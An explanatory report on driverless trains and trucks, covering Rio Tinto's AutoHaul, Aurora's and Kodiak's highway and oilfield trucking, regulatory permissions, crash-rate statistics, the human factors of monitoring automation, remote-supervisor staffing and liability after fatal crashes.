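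Rio Tinto said its signalling and AutoHaul were safe but suspended a procedure called "on-site override", according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*. The national safety bureau chose not to investigate, while the rail regulator continued its inquiry (Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*). The suspension suggests that the company was worried about how staff could override the system's normal protections, as WorkSafe WA had been after the 2019 haul-truck incident, but it doesn't establish what caused the collision.

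Trains with drivers have had serious accidents in the same region. In November 2018, a loaded ore train owned by the mining company BHP ran away while its driver was out of the cab. Workers sent to help had started applying handbrakes to the wrong train. The runaway travelled more than 90 km before staff in Perth deliberately derailed it, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019). ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) describes how a BHP driver who had been sleeping badly ran into a stationary train at low speed in March 2024. These cases are too few to show which railway is safer, but they show that a driver doesn't reliably prevent a collision, even with another train.

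### What made AutoHaul possible

Ownership probably mattered most. Rio Tinto owns the track, the trains and the ore, so it both paid for the crossings, signalling and locomotives and gained from the extra capacity. It could equip almost every train without persuading other operators, and choose one technical system for the whole railway.

Removing drivers is also easier because the trains carry only ore. A stopped train may block the line for hours, which is expensive, but like a haul truck, it has no passengers to evacuate.

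The sparse population keeps the number of crossings manageable. The AutoHaul network has 47 active crossings on 1,866 km of track, or about one every 40 km, while Australia as a whole has roughly one crossing of any kind every 4 km. The comparison is slightly unfair because the national figure includes crossings without lights or barriers, but a busier railway would still need to protect many more places.

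A similar pattern is emerging in the United States on a much smaller scale. Intramotev, which makes self-propelled rail cars, has worked with railway companies on uses outside federal regulation, such as loops at mines and factories. It now plans to put its cars on a railway owned by the city of Columbia, Missouri, with help from a $16 million grant, according to Progressive Railroading's *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars*.

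But these conditions don't make driverless trains inevitable. BHP also runs heavy ore trains through the Pilbara, yet it was "not taking robo-train route" in October 2020, according to a headline in Mining Monthly's *AutoHaul*. It still had drivers in 2024. BHP may have had less to gain. If a company's mines or ports limit its output, a faster railway won't increase its ore sales, and savings on drivers' wages alone may not justify a decade of work.

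## What has it taken to remove the driver from a truck on a public road?

A company that runs driverless trucks on a public highway has far less control over the road than Rio Tinto has over its railway. The American companies that have removed the driver first limited their trucks to a few routes where driving is fairly predictable. They also needed a truck with backup systems, a manufacturer willing to accept an empty cab, and a state that allowed one.

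The developer Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. It said this was the first commercial self-driving service with heavy trucks on US public roads (Arminas, 2025, *Aurora starts driverless delivery in Texas*).

### How a truck's domain is drawn

A truck's operational design domain (ODD) starts with named routes, which the industry calls lanes. Most of Aurora's are interstate highways, where traffic on each side moves in one direction and there are no traffic lights and few pedestrians. The difficult parts are at the ends, on city streets and in customers' yards. At first, Aurora avoided most of these by running between its own terminals near the highway and leaving local deliveries to human drivers. Container terminals also use machines in the middle and people at the edges.

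Weather and darkness set further limits, because rain and fog reduce what the sensors can detect. The trailer also affects the truck's stopping distance, its behavior in a crosswind and what its sensors can detect behind it, so tests with one type of trailer don't automatically cover another.

A truck has one big advantage over a train, its short stopping distance. The sensors on Aurora's newest trucks have a range of up to a kilometre, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), more than nine times the 106 m that a truck needs to brake from 105 km/h in the earlier example. On a straight road in clear weather, the truck can therefore react to an obstacle long before it has to brake hard.

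### How the domain grows

Aurora widened its operational design domain (ODD) through a series of software releases, testing each one before letting trucks operate in the new conditions without a driver.

| Release | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| First | April 2025 | Dallas–Houston |
| Second | July 2025 | Driving at night |
| Third | Autumn 2025 | Fort Worth–El Paso, about 600 miles |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Fort Worth–Phoenix, about 1,000 miles, and driving in rain, fog and heavy wind |

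The fourth release probably mattered most. In 2025, weather limited driverless running in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time, according to Awan (2026), in *Aurora expands driverless truck operations across the Sun Belt*. If a truck could otherwise run 20 hours a day, losing 40 percent of them would leave an average of

20 × 0.6 = 12 hours,

barely more than the 11 hours that federal rules let one person drive. A carrier would also need drivers on standby for bad days. The extra working time that makes a driverless truck attractive therefore depended on teaching it to drive in the rain.

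New routes have become quicker to add. After a person drives a route once, Aurora's software can build most of the map with little human help. But Aurora still has to validate the route before it runs trucks there without a safety operator. In February 2026, it was serving several customers' own sites with an operator in the cab because it hadn't yet validated those routes, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026).

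The company's safety case links the tests to the decision to remove the driver. Its main claim is that the truck is acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Engineers break that claim into smaller ones, such as that the truck drives competently in normal conditions and that it reaches a safe state after a fault. They continue until each claim is specific enough to test. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), writes in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that the case for the first launch covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. Awan reports more than four million tests for the fourth release.

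Those totals measure effort more than safety, since a million tests of easy situations would prove little. Aurora itself decides when its safety case is complete. Australia's rail regulator had to accredit AutoHaul before Rio Tinto could run it, but no US federal agency approves a truck's driving software before it goes into service.

### Why an observer returned to the cab

Aurora's first driverless trucks were built by Paccar, the manufacturer of Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks. On 16 May 2025, a few weeks after the launch, Urmson announced that Paccar wanted somebody in the driver's seat because some parts of its trucks were still prototypes. An observer who had been riding in the back on some trips moved to the front.

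Urmson said that Aurora's testing showed nobody was needed there, but that the company respected a long-standing partner's request. By then its trucks had covered more than 6,000 driverless miles. The software, not the observer, would remain responsible for all the driving, including pulling over after a fault.

To operate without an observer, Aurora turned to another manufacturer's trucks. In October 2025, it announced that it would put its next hardware on a new fleet, which managers said would allow "driverless operation without a partner requested observer" (*AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). It bought LT Series tractors from International and hired the engineering company Roush to install its equipment and the backup systems. Aurora planned to start in the second quarter of 2026 but announced the launch on 22 July, beginning on the original Dallas–Houston route, as Lockridge (2026)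 reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*.

The new trucks have no observer, although a roadside-assistance worker may sometimes ride in the back on longer routes to deal with problems such as a burst tyre. Those trips are still driverless, though not unattended. Aurora says these workers don't monitor the driving.

The observer returned because Paccar, which built the truck, asked for one. Texas law, the highway and Aurora's view of its own software had not changed. Paccar's reason was technical, and a manufacturer may know things about its prototype parts that a software company doesn't. But its caution has lasted longer than the first trucks' problems might suggest. In July 2026, its chief executive said that Paccar did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks yet, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation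 hardware work* (2026). Paccar and Aurora are now preparing to build the next generation of equipment into trucks on Paccar's assembly lines, so Paccar may be waiting for a truck designed to run without a driver.

### A small service with a large budget

Aurora was operating 25 trucks on 29 July 2026, but only "a handful" were the new International model. It expected to have 20 to 25 of the new trucks by the end of September and a couple of hundred trucks in total by the end of the year, when Roush expected to be delivering 20 a week. The year-end target is demanding but possible, since the fleet would reach just under 200 if deliveries rose steadily from about two a week to 20 over the last three months of the year.

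Aurora's network has ten routes. Transport Topics lists five pairs of cities, including Dallas and Laredo, which would make ten routes if Aurora counts each direction separately.

Aurora (2026) reports that its system had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Almost all of them must have had an observer on board, because the new trucks had not yet launched. The total is small for a freight company. Aurora's busiest truck covered almost 18,000 miles in one month in 2025, so two trucks at that pace would have matched the fleet's average monthly mileage for the first half of 2026.

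The possible savings per truck are large. Suppose a driver costs a carrier $0.90 a mile in pay and benefits and a driverless truck covers 200,000 miles a year. Removing the driver would save

200,000 × $0.90 = $180,000 a year.

Both numbers are assumptions, and the saving leaves out Aurora's fee, remote supervisors and roadside help. Aurora spent $211 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $2 million. Even if it could keep the entire saving, it would need about 4,700 trucks to cover that spending. The largest order it has announced is from the carrier Hirschbach, which plans to buy 500 trucks, with deliveries from 2027.

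A mine can recover the cost of automating its trucks within a few years because the supplier has already developed the system and the site is small. Companies building autonomous highway trucks are still paying to develop their systems. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups", and the high cost of development helps explain those failures.

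### Starting on oilfield roads

Kodiak, one of Aurora's main competitors, removed the driver first where there was less traffic. Its customer Atlas Energy Solutions hauls sand for oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin, which lies mostly in west Texas. Atlas planned to use driverless trucks only on private lease roads, which lead to the wells, according to JPT's *Automated Sand Hauling in the Permian Ready for Public Roads*. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that by late 2025, Atlas was running ten of Kodiak's trucks without drivers.

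These roads are more like mine roads than interstates. They are rough and dusty, but speeds are lower, few outsiders use them, and a stopped truck is less dangerous. Kodiak can gain experience running trucks with empty cabs there before it takes on fast traffic. But much of this experience doesn't transfer to highways, because a lease road has no merging cars or lane closures.

Kodiak planned to launch driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026. In September, it said its safety case for the service was 93 percent complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That figure measures progress through the work, and the last 7 percent could include the claims that are hardest to support.

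Aurora is also hauling sand in the Permian, but on public roads. Its customer Detmar Logistics ordered 30 trucks for a route of about 57 miles between Midland and a sand mine at Monahans. The route combines interstate, local and private roads, and the trucks have to position themselves under silos for loading. Detmar expected each truck to work up to 20 hours a day and the fleet to double its capacity for the customer. The trucks started with a person supervising in the cab, and the plan was to remove that person starting in the second quarter of 2026.

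A third company, Bot Auto, completed a 230-mile commercial delivery in Texas in April 2026 with no safety driver, observer or remote operator, according to OECD's *Bot Auto Completes First Fully Humanless Commercial Truck Delivery in Texas*. This goes further than Aurora's early service, which had an observer. But one successful trip doesn't show that the truck can run the same route every day, through roadworks and storms, which is a much harder test.

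Operators elsewhere have mostly started with narrower tasks. In 2019, the Swedish company Einride ran an electric truck with no cab at very low speed on a short stretch of public road. In China, Pony.ai has developed convoys in which a person rides in the first truck and the others follow automatically. A 2021 German law allows driverless Level 4 vehicles in approved areas if a remote supervisor is available. Even so, the Swedish manufacturer Volvo is launching its automated trucks in Texas. It started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston for the logistics company DSV in May 2026 and for the technology firm AVI-SPL in June, and plans to begin running without drivers in early 2027.

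### Who has to give permission

Texas has allowed vehicles with nobody on board since 2017 if they can obey traffic law, are registered and insured, and carry a data recorder. A 2025 law also requires commercial driverless fleets to get state authorisation, which officials can suspend or restrict if the vehicles endanger the public. The state doesn't repeat each company's tests and relies mainly on the company's statement that its vehicles meet the requirements.

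California banned even the testing of automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. In August, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits under the new rules, which the Teamsters union is challenging in court. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road* that a safety driver must stay at the wheel and that trucks may not test on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less unless they are taking a direct route between destinations.

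State borders are part of a driverless truck's operational design domain (ODD). An Aurora truck that has driven itself from Fort Worth to Phoenix could physically continue west on the same interstate, but Aurora would need a test permit and a safety driver on board for the truck to keep driving itself in California.

Federal rules apply in every state and were written for trucks with drivers. Three of them show how much work it takes to run a truck without one.

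The first concerns breakdowns. When a truck stops on a highway, the driver has ten minutes to set out warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck that stops on the shoulder can't place them. Aurora and Waymo, which then also had a truck programme, asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024, then granted Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025. The lights start immediately and spare a person from walking beside fast traffic, but they can't warn drivers coming round a bend as early as a triangle 200 feet back.

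Inspections raise a similar problem. Before setting off, a driver must be satisfied that the truck is in safe working order, and roadside officers often need the driver's help to check brakes and lights. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of enforcement officials and industry, has designed an alternative for driverless trucks, in which specially trained staff inspect the truck before it leaves and at set intervals on the way. The truck then transmits its status to officers, who can let it pass inspection stations without stopping.

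Hours-of-service rules, which limit how long drivers can work, have a different effect. The Fort Worth–Phoenix route takes more than 15 hours of driving, according to Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments*. A person driving alone must stop after 11 hours and take 10 hours off, so the trip takes at least

11 + 10 + 4 = 25 hours.

A driverless truck doesn't have to stop for rest, so it could make the trip in about 15 hours, or 40 percent less time. Aurora says this cuts the time "nearly in half," which is a slight exaggeration. Two drivers taking turns could match the driverless truck, but the carrier would have to pay both.

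These rules depend on what the person in the cab is there to do. An official at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance told Overdrive that driving limits, such as the 11-hour maximum, apply to a safety driver who may have to take over but not to an observer who has no interaction with the vehicle. Aurora's observers hold commercial licences and still have to record their time on duty, and company policy gives them meal and toilet breaks.

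A truck with nobody on board has no driver's hours to record. The fleet software company Samsara has added a feature that marks the automated parts of a trip so that carriers don't count them toward any driver's hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

### What 440,000 miles can show

In February 2026, Aurora (2026) reported 250,000 driverless miles with no collisions attributed to its system. In July, the company announced a total of nearly 440,000 miles but gave no new collision count. Even if there were still no such collisions, the true rate could be above zero, because a truck that causes a crash every million miles on average would probably also have had none over that distance.

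Statisticians handle this by asking how high the true rate could be before a clean record became unlikely. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

For 440,000 miles, the upper bound is

3 / 440,000 ≈ 6.8 collisions per million miles,

or about one every 147,000 miles. With only the 250,000 miles for which Aurora has reported a clean record, the bound is 12 per million.

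Human drivers do much better than either figure. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, American police reported crashes involving about 520,000 large trucks in 2021. Such trucks covered about 330 billion miles that year, so about 1.6 trucks were in a reported crash for every million miles driven. About 117,000 of the trucks were in crashes that injured somebody, and about 5,700 were in fatal ones. Since Aurora counts only collisions attributed to its own system, the fairest comparison is with crashes that the truck driver caused. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that truck drivers caused half of the crashes.

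| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles, if half are the truck driver's fault | Chance that human drivers would have none in 440,000 miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate than humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported to police | 0.8 | 70% | Almost 4 million |
| Injury | 0.18 | 92% | 17 million |
| Fatal | 0.0086 | 99.6% | 350 million |

Ordinary human drivers would therefore have had about a 70 percent chance of matching Aurora's record. The mileage is enough to rule out a truck that causes a crash every few days, but not to show whether the truck is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

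A developer with a larger fleet would answer the easier questions quickly. Two hundred trucks each driving 10,000 miles a month would cover 4 million miles in two months and 17 million in less than nine. They would take more than 14 years to cover the 350 million miles needed to assess fatal crashes. Even a truck twice as safe as a human driver would probably cause at least one fatal crash over that distance, so its developer would need still more mileage to prove the truck was safer.

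The table makes Aurora's trucks and human drivers look easier to compare than they are. Aurora decides which collisions to attribute to its system, and its threshold may differ from a police officer's. The human figures cover all kinds of road and weather, whereas Aurora's trucks drove mostly on interstates and, in 2025, avoided much of the bad weather. Human drivers would also crash less often under those conditions.

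The formula assumes that the truck stays the same, but Aurora has released new software several times and then moved to a different vehicle with new sensors. When the International trucks launched without an observer, the 440,000 miles had come from the old fleet. Those miles provided some evidence about the software but very little about how the new truck would handle a failed brake or sensor, so Aurora had to rely on its safety case for that. A clean road record is mainly useful for checking whether the safety case has missed a common problem.

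### When a regulator takes roads away

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has driven enough miles to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, which Aurora has not. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but over that many miles, chance can't explain a gap of that size.

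California still barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

The ban is consistent with the crash figures. An average over millions of ordinary miles is a poor measure of how a car handles a situation it meets once in a hundred thousand trips, and a car that drives into a work zone can kill several people at once. Crash rates also leave out near misses. The regulator had good reason to act on how the cars failed without waiting for an injury.

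The whole service didn't have to shut down, and Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where the problem hadn't occurred. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company had completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, a record for the state. An ODD can therefore shrink as well as grow, and a regulator that can remove one kind of road from it has a more useful power than one that can only approve or ban a vehicle.

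The same order would be much harder on a trucking company. A taxi can take a slower route through the city, but a long-distance truck barred from highways could drive itself almost nowhere. Carriers would have to find drivers at short notice or leave the freight where it was.

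## What does a person on board contribute once the vehicle drives itself?

On an ordinary trip, a person on board might watch for hazards, take over the driving, fix faults, help passengers or reassure other people. The case for keeping someone on board usually depends on these contributions. A qualified driver in every cab would also let a carrier keep delivering if a regulator barred its trucks from driving themselves on highways, but paying drivers only for that possibility is expensive.

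A person needs to watch for hazards only where sensors can't do it well enough, as on a GoA2 train, where nothing else monitors the track. Cameras could send the view to a control room, but some information would be lost. The EU's railway agency points out that controllers of driverless metros rely entirely on screens, without the sounds and vibrations a driver would notice (ERA, 2022).

A person on board is most valuable for taking over when there is little time, but that is also when an inattentive person is least able to do it. A truck at 105 km/h covers 29 metres a second. If the person in the cab looks up and needs five seconds to understand the situation, the truck travels almost 150 metres in that time, which is further than it needs to brake to a stop. If the vehicle can wait safely for a few minutes, someone elsewhere can often help instead.

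Someone has to fix faults in person, but they can arrive later, as AutoHaul's response teams and roving metro staff do. Passengers sometimes can't wait that long. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) lists what staff do on passenger trains on Sweden's Iron Ore Line. A control room could handle some of these tasks, such as announcing delays, but staff also put out fires, give first aid, operate the wheelchair lift and lead evacuations.

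A person on board may provide reassurance just by being present. Paccar wanted an observer in Aurora's trucks even though the observer did none of the driving, and passengers are warier of GoA4 trains partly because no staff are on board.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the equipment and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

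After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for something that rarely happens. An alarm can detect it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and handling a fault is likely to take more skill than normal operation. The first people to supervise an automated system can rely on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors can't. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act on much less information.

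Monitoring an automated system is a "very boring but very responsible" job. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Better equipment gives operators fewer chances to practise, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Her paper is an argument based on earlier research, not an experiment. Alarms and displays have improved since 1983, but the argument doesn't depend on the technology of the time. An observer on a 15-hour truck route or a GoA2 driver on a quiet line has the same problem.

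Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, it should be automatic. If people have only seconds to respond, the response also has to be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system. People are useful when there is time to think, provided they stay in practice by controlling the process for part of each shift or training on a simulator.

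### What happens to train drivers

Brandenburger and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have tested much of this on professional train drivers. *Effects of expertise for automatic train operations* (Brandenburger and Jipp, 2017) measured how quickly 26 drivers in a realistic simulator reacted to critical events. Drivers reacted more slowly when the train controlled its own speed, as it does at GoA2. The experiment found no significant effect of expertise, so it gives no reason to think that experienced drivers avoid this slowdown.

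A person on board may become fatigued. *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) found that drivers' fatigue grew significantly over two hours in a simulator. But the study tested both manual and automated driving, and two hours of either could make a driver tired.

The evidence on workload is less clear. *Automation in Railway Operations* (Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues) asked 29 drivers to rate their workload on a scale where 100 was ideal and lower scores meant too little to do. The average was 96 with an older German protection system, 75 when driving manually under ETCS, and 66 when ATO drove under ETCS. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Most of the drop was already present when drivers drove manually under ETCS, perhaps because ETCS displays the speed limit in the cab and leaves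 the driver less to work out. The track could also be responsible, since the ETCS sections were high-speed lines and the other section was rural.

The same researchers tested 13 signallers, who set the routes for trains. Automatic route-setting cut their average score from 103 to 82, which was still much closer to ideal than the drivers' 66.

These results suggest that GoA2 is a poor level of automation to stop at, because the driver has less to do but remains the only protection against a person or a car on the track. *Remote Control of Automation* (Brandenburger, 2021) draws on several simulator studies and reports that workload, fatigue and responses to failures got worse at intermediate grades of automation, but improved at high grades when staff worked remotely and dealt with trains that needed help. It attributes much of the harm to monotony.

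Naumann and Brandenburger's *From GoA2 to Remote Operation* calls this remote job "train operator". The operator is responsible for an area instead of a single train. Between alerts, the operator plans, communicates with others and monitors traffic.

Brandenburger's article for the European Union Agency for Railways reports a more balanced workload and less fatigue in this role than at GoA2. The evidence on performance is weaker, because he had no comparable measure for GoA3. The advantage also depends on how often trains need help. Researchers can make sure that they do in a simulator, but a remote operator whose trains almost never fail would have the boring job that Bainbridge described.

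### A Dutch test with drivers and traffic controllers

The report by Dressler and colleagues, published in March 2026 as part of Europe's R2DATO project, examines how GoA2 would affect the wider railway. For the Swedish part, researchers observed drivers and on-board staff at GoA1 and predicted how each task would change under GoA2. They expected drivers to become bored, tired and less practised, and on-board staff to become more important for watching the platform. Nobody has yet checked these predictions against real GoA2 service. The predictions also draw on earlier research, including Brandenburger's, so they add little independent evidence.

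The Dutch part was an experiment in a Utrecht simulator, where seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers ran a simulated busy part of the network that includes Schiphol Airport. Traffic controllers set routes and handle incidents, while network controllers replan or cancel trains. Teams usually had one driver, two traffic controllers and one network controller.

The teams worked through two situations, first with today's trains and then with every train at GoA2. One situation had three trains running 6 to 10 minutes late. In the other, police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed elsewhere. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7.

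| Average workload | Delays, today's trains | Delays, GoA2 | Disruption, today's trains | Disruption, GoA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Drivers' workload barely changed, but controllers' workload rose. The increase was statistically significant for delays but not for disruption. Dutch traffic controllers currently handle a late train by changing when its route is set, without changing the timetable. A GoA2 train follows the timetable it receives, so network controllers had to replan each late train, using software that didn't detect or resolve conflicts between trains. Better software and procedures could remove much of this extra work.

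Participants' trust in automation also fell during the day, from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5. Some drivers wanted the display to show when the train was about to brake, because they would still be responsible for it. Bainbridge had similarly argued that people can check a computer's decisions only if they can follow how it makes them.

Every team used today's trains first, and participants said the second round was easier because they already knew the situations. Familiarity therefore can't explain why controllers' workload rose, although software bugs and an unfamiliar workstation might. The results for drivers are much weaker. All seven were test drivers who had used GoA2 before, and only three rated their workload for the GoA2 delays. The simulator couldn't reproduce an accident, and technical problems made the performance data unusable, so the experiment can't show whether a GoA2 driver would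 take over in time.

### What a remote supervisor can't do

The best argument for keeping people on board is that they contribute most in degraded mode, when the train can't run normally. If automatic train protection (ATP) fails, somebody may have to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. If snow blocks a set of points, a Swedish driver may get out and try to clear it. If football fans force the doors, an employee in the carriage can talk to them, find out whether anyone is hurt and check that the doors have closed properly.

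A remote supervisor can do some of the work of a person on board. With working cameras and a good connection, they can drive a train slowly, speak to passengers and call the police. But they can't walk through the train to trace a smell of smoke or help an injured passenger, and on a rural line, help might take an hour to arrive. A GoA3 attendant doesn't have to stay at the front window, so they can check tickets and help passengers, and take charge when something goes wrong.

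Remote staff for road vehicles often have a narrower role. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff don't drive its taxis. Some can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had never done this in service on US roads. Limiting remote staff to advice makes connection delays less dangerous, because the car still steers and brakes itself. If someone were driving a car remotely at 105 km/h with a quarter-second delay, the car would be about 7 m ahead of where it appeared to be on their screen.

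Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that vehicles with nobody on board need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than those with a safety driver. None of the seven US companies it questioned, including Aurora and Waymo, disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders can't tell how many vehicles one person could safely supervise.

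### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Suppose a fleet has 100 vehicles, each needs help once every eight hours, and each call takes three minutes. The work for the remote supervisor is

100 / 8 × 3 = 37.5 minutes an hour.

One person could apparently manage the whole fleet and have more than 20 minutes an hour to spare. But the calls won't arrive at regular intervals. If they come at random and vary in length around the three-minute average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of

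3 × 0.625 / (1 − 0.625) = 5 minutes,

where 0.625 is the share of the hour that the supervisor is busy. The same kind of calculation gives very different results for other control rooms.

| Vehicles | Supervisors | Calls that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 2 | 15% | 19 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 | 13% | 6 seconds |

The first and last rows both have 100 vehicles per supervisor, but somebody is much more likely to be free in a larger control room. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the fleet. The ratio an operator needs also depends heavily on how often vehicles need help. If each of the 100 vehicles called once an hour instead, the calls would fully occupy five people, and the operator would need more than five to keep waits short.

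Reported ratios of vehicles to remote staff differ widely. Mining Digital's *CiDi Eyes Overseas Expansion for Autonomous Mining* says one person can monitor about 100 CiDi trucks, four times as many as the mine controller mentioned earlier. Pitts cautions that this ratio applies only in some mines and depends on their layout, traffic and communications. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 taxis in February 2026, or about one for every 43. China long required about one for every three taxis but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026).

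Waymo's figures also imply that its taxis receive less than two minutes of help per ride on average. With 70 people on duty at any time, staff work a total of 705,600 minutes a week, including time spent waiting for calls, and Waymo reported 400,000 rides a week.

These ratios don't measure how capable the vehicles are. A higher ratio is acceptable in a mine because a haul truck that waits five minutes for help loses only time, while a taxi stopped in traffic may be in danger. China's old rule partly reflected concern about taxi drivers' jobs.

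### When every vehicle needs help at once

The queueing calculation assumes that one vehicle's problem has nothing to do with another's. A shared fault breaks that assumption. If a software error stops all 100 vehicles and each still needs three minutes of attention, one supervisor has

100 × 3 = 300 minutes

of work, and the last vehicle waits almost five hours. To deal with all of them within 15 minutes, the operator would need 20 supervisors, or one for every five vehicles.

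A blocked road might affect only 20 vehicles, but one person would still need an hour to deal with them one at a time. Supervisors could save most of that time by closing the road on the digital map and rerouting every vehicle at once. But a mistake in that instruction would also affect every vehicle, as with the wrong maps and instructions in mines.

Lost communications are worse, because extra supervisors can't help vehicles they can't contact. Each vehicle has to get to a safe state by itself, and someone may have to travel to it. That trip has its own risks, as the 2019 communications failure at an Australian mine showed.

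When the network fails, a fleet of 100 vehicles with a person in each already has someone at every stranded vehicle, but the operator has to pay all 100 people every day. If nobody is on board, the operator needs enough staff on call to reach stranded vehicles before waiting becomes dangerous, which happens much sooner in a metro tunnel than in a mine.

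## Who is liable when nobody is on board?

A company usually pays for a crash even when its driver caused it, so removing the driver mostly changes what the victim's family has to prove and which company pays.

### How victims recover money

In a negligence claim, the family has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the death. If a truck driver at work looks at a phone and hits and kills someone, the driver is negligent. The employer has to pay because employers are legally liable for mistakes their staff make on the job. The family doesn't need to prove that the company itself did anything wrong.

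Without a driver, the family usually can't use this route. Software can't be negligent in law, so they have to show that people at the company were careless, for example by releasing the software before testing it properly. If a remote supervisor gave the vehicle a wrong instruction, the family could still use the original route, because the supervisor is also an employee.

Product liability law lets a victim claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But proving the defect can be expensive. In Texas, a victim who blames a product's design generally has to show that a safer alternative design existed. For driving software, that could mean paying experts to examine code and test data.

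Some laws provide compensation without proof of carelessness or a defect. Workers' compensation pays injured employees or their dependants regardless of who was at fault, and in most American states the employee gives up the right to sue the employer in return. Germany holds railway operators strictly liable, so they must pay for deaths and injuries their trains cause even if they did nothing wrong. The main exception is for harm caused by an extraordinary outside event.

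Compulsory motor insurance ensures that victims can collect some money. British policies must cover injuries to other people without limit. An American trucking company carrying ordinary freight between states needs only $750,000 of cover, a minimum set in the 1980s.

### One death in four settings

Suppose an automated system fails to recognise an electrician in a vehicle's path, and the vehicle kills him.

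A man killed by a driverless truck at an iron-ore mine in Western Australia would probably be working for the mining company or a contractor. His employer's workers' compensation insurer pays his family a lump sum regardless of fault. If he worked for a contractor, the family may also sue the mine operator for negligence, perhaps because it let him into an area where trucks were running. The operator can then claim against the supplier of the driverless system, although their contract probably settles much of this in advance. The hardest dispute is likely to be over whether everyone followed the site's traffic rules, a question that also arises at mines with drivers. The state can also prosecute for industrial manslaughter, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

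If a passenger falls from a platform on Nuremberg's driverless metro, where sensors monitor the track in place of platform doors, and the sensors fail to detect him, the operator has to pay even if it maintained them perfectly. German law limits this strict liability to €600,000 per person, or €36,000 a year, so a passenger or family with larger losses has to prove negligence to recover the rest. A court can also reduce the award if the passenger was careless. The operator may then claim against the company that supplied the sensors. Most of this is settled, because the basic rule dates from 1871 and applies whether or not the train has a driver.

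If a driverless truck hits a man changing a tyre on the shoulder of a Texas interstate, whom his family sues depends on who runs the truck. Aurora's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, describes two business models. In the first, which the company uses now, Aurora owns or leases the trucks and sells transport by the mile. It is both the developer and the carrier, so the family sues Aurora, and Aurora's insurer pays up to the policy limit. Aurora can then try to recover part of the money from International, which built the truck, from Roush, which installed the equipment, or from a parts supplier.

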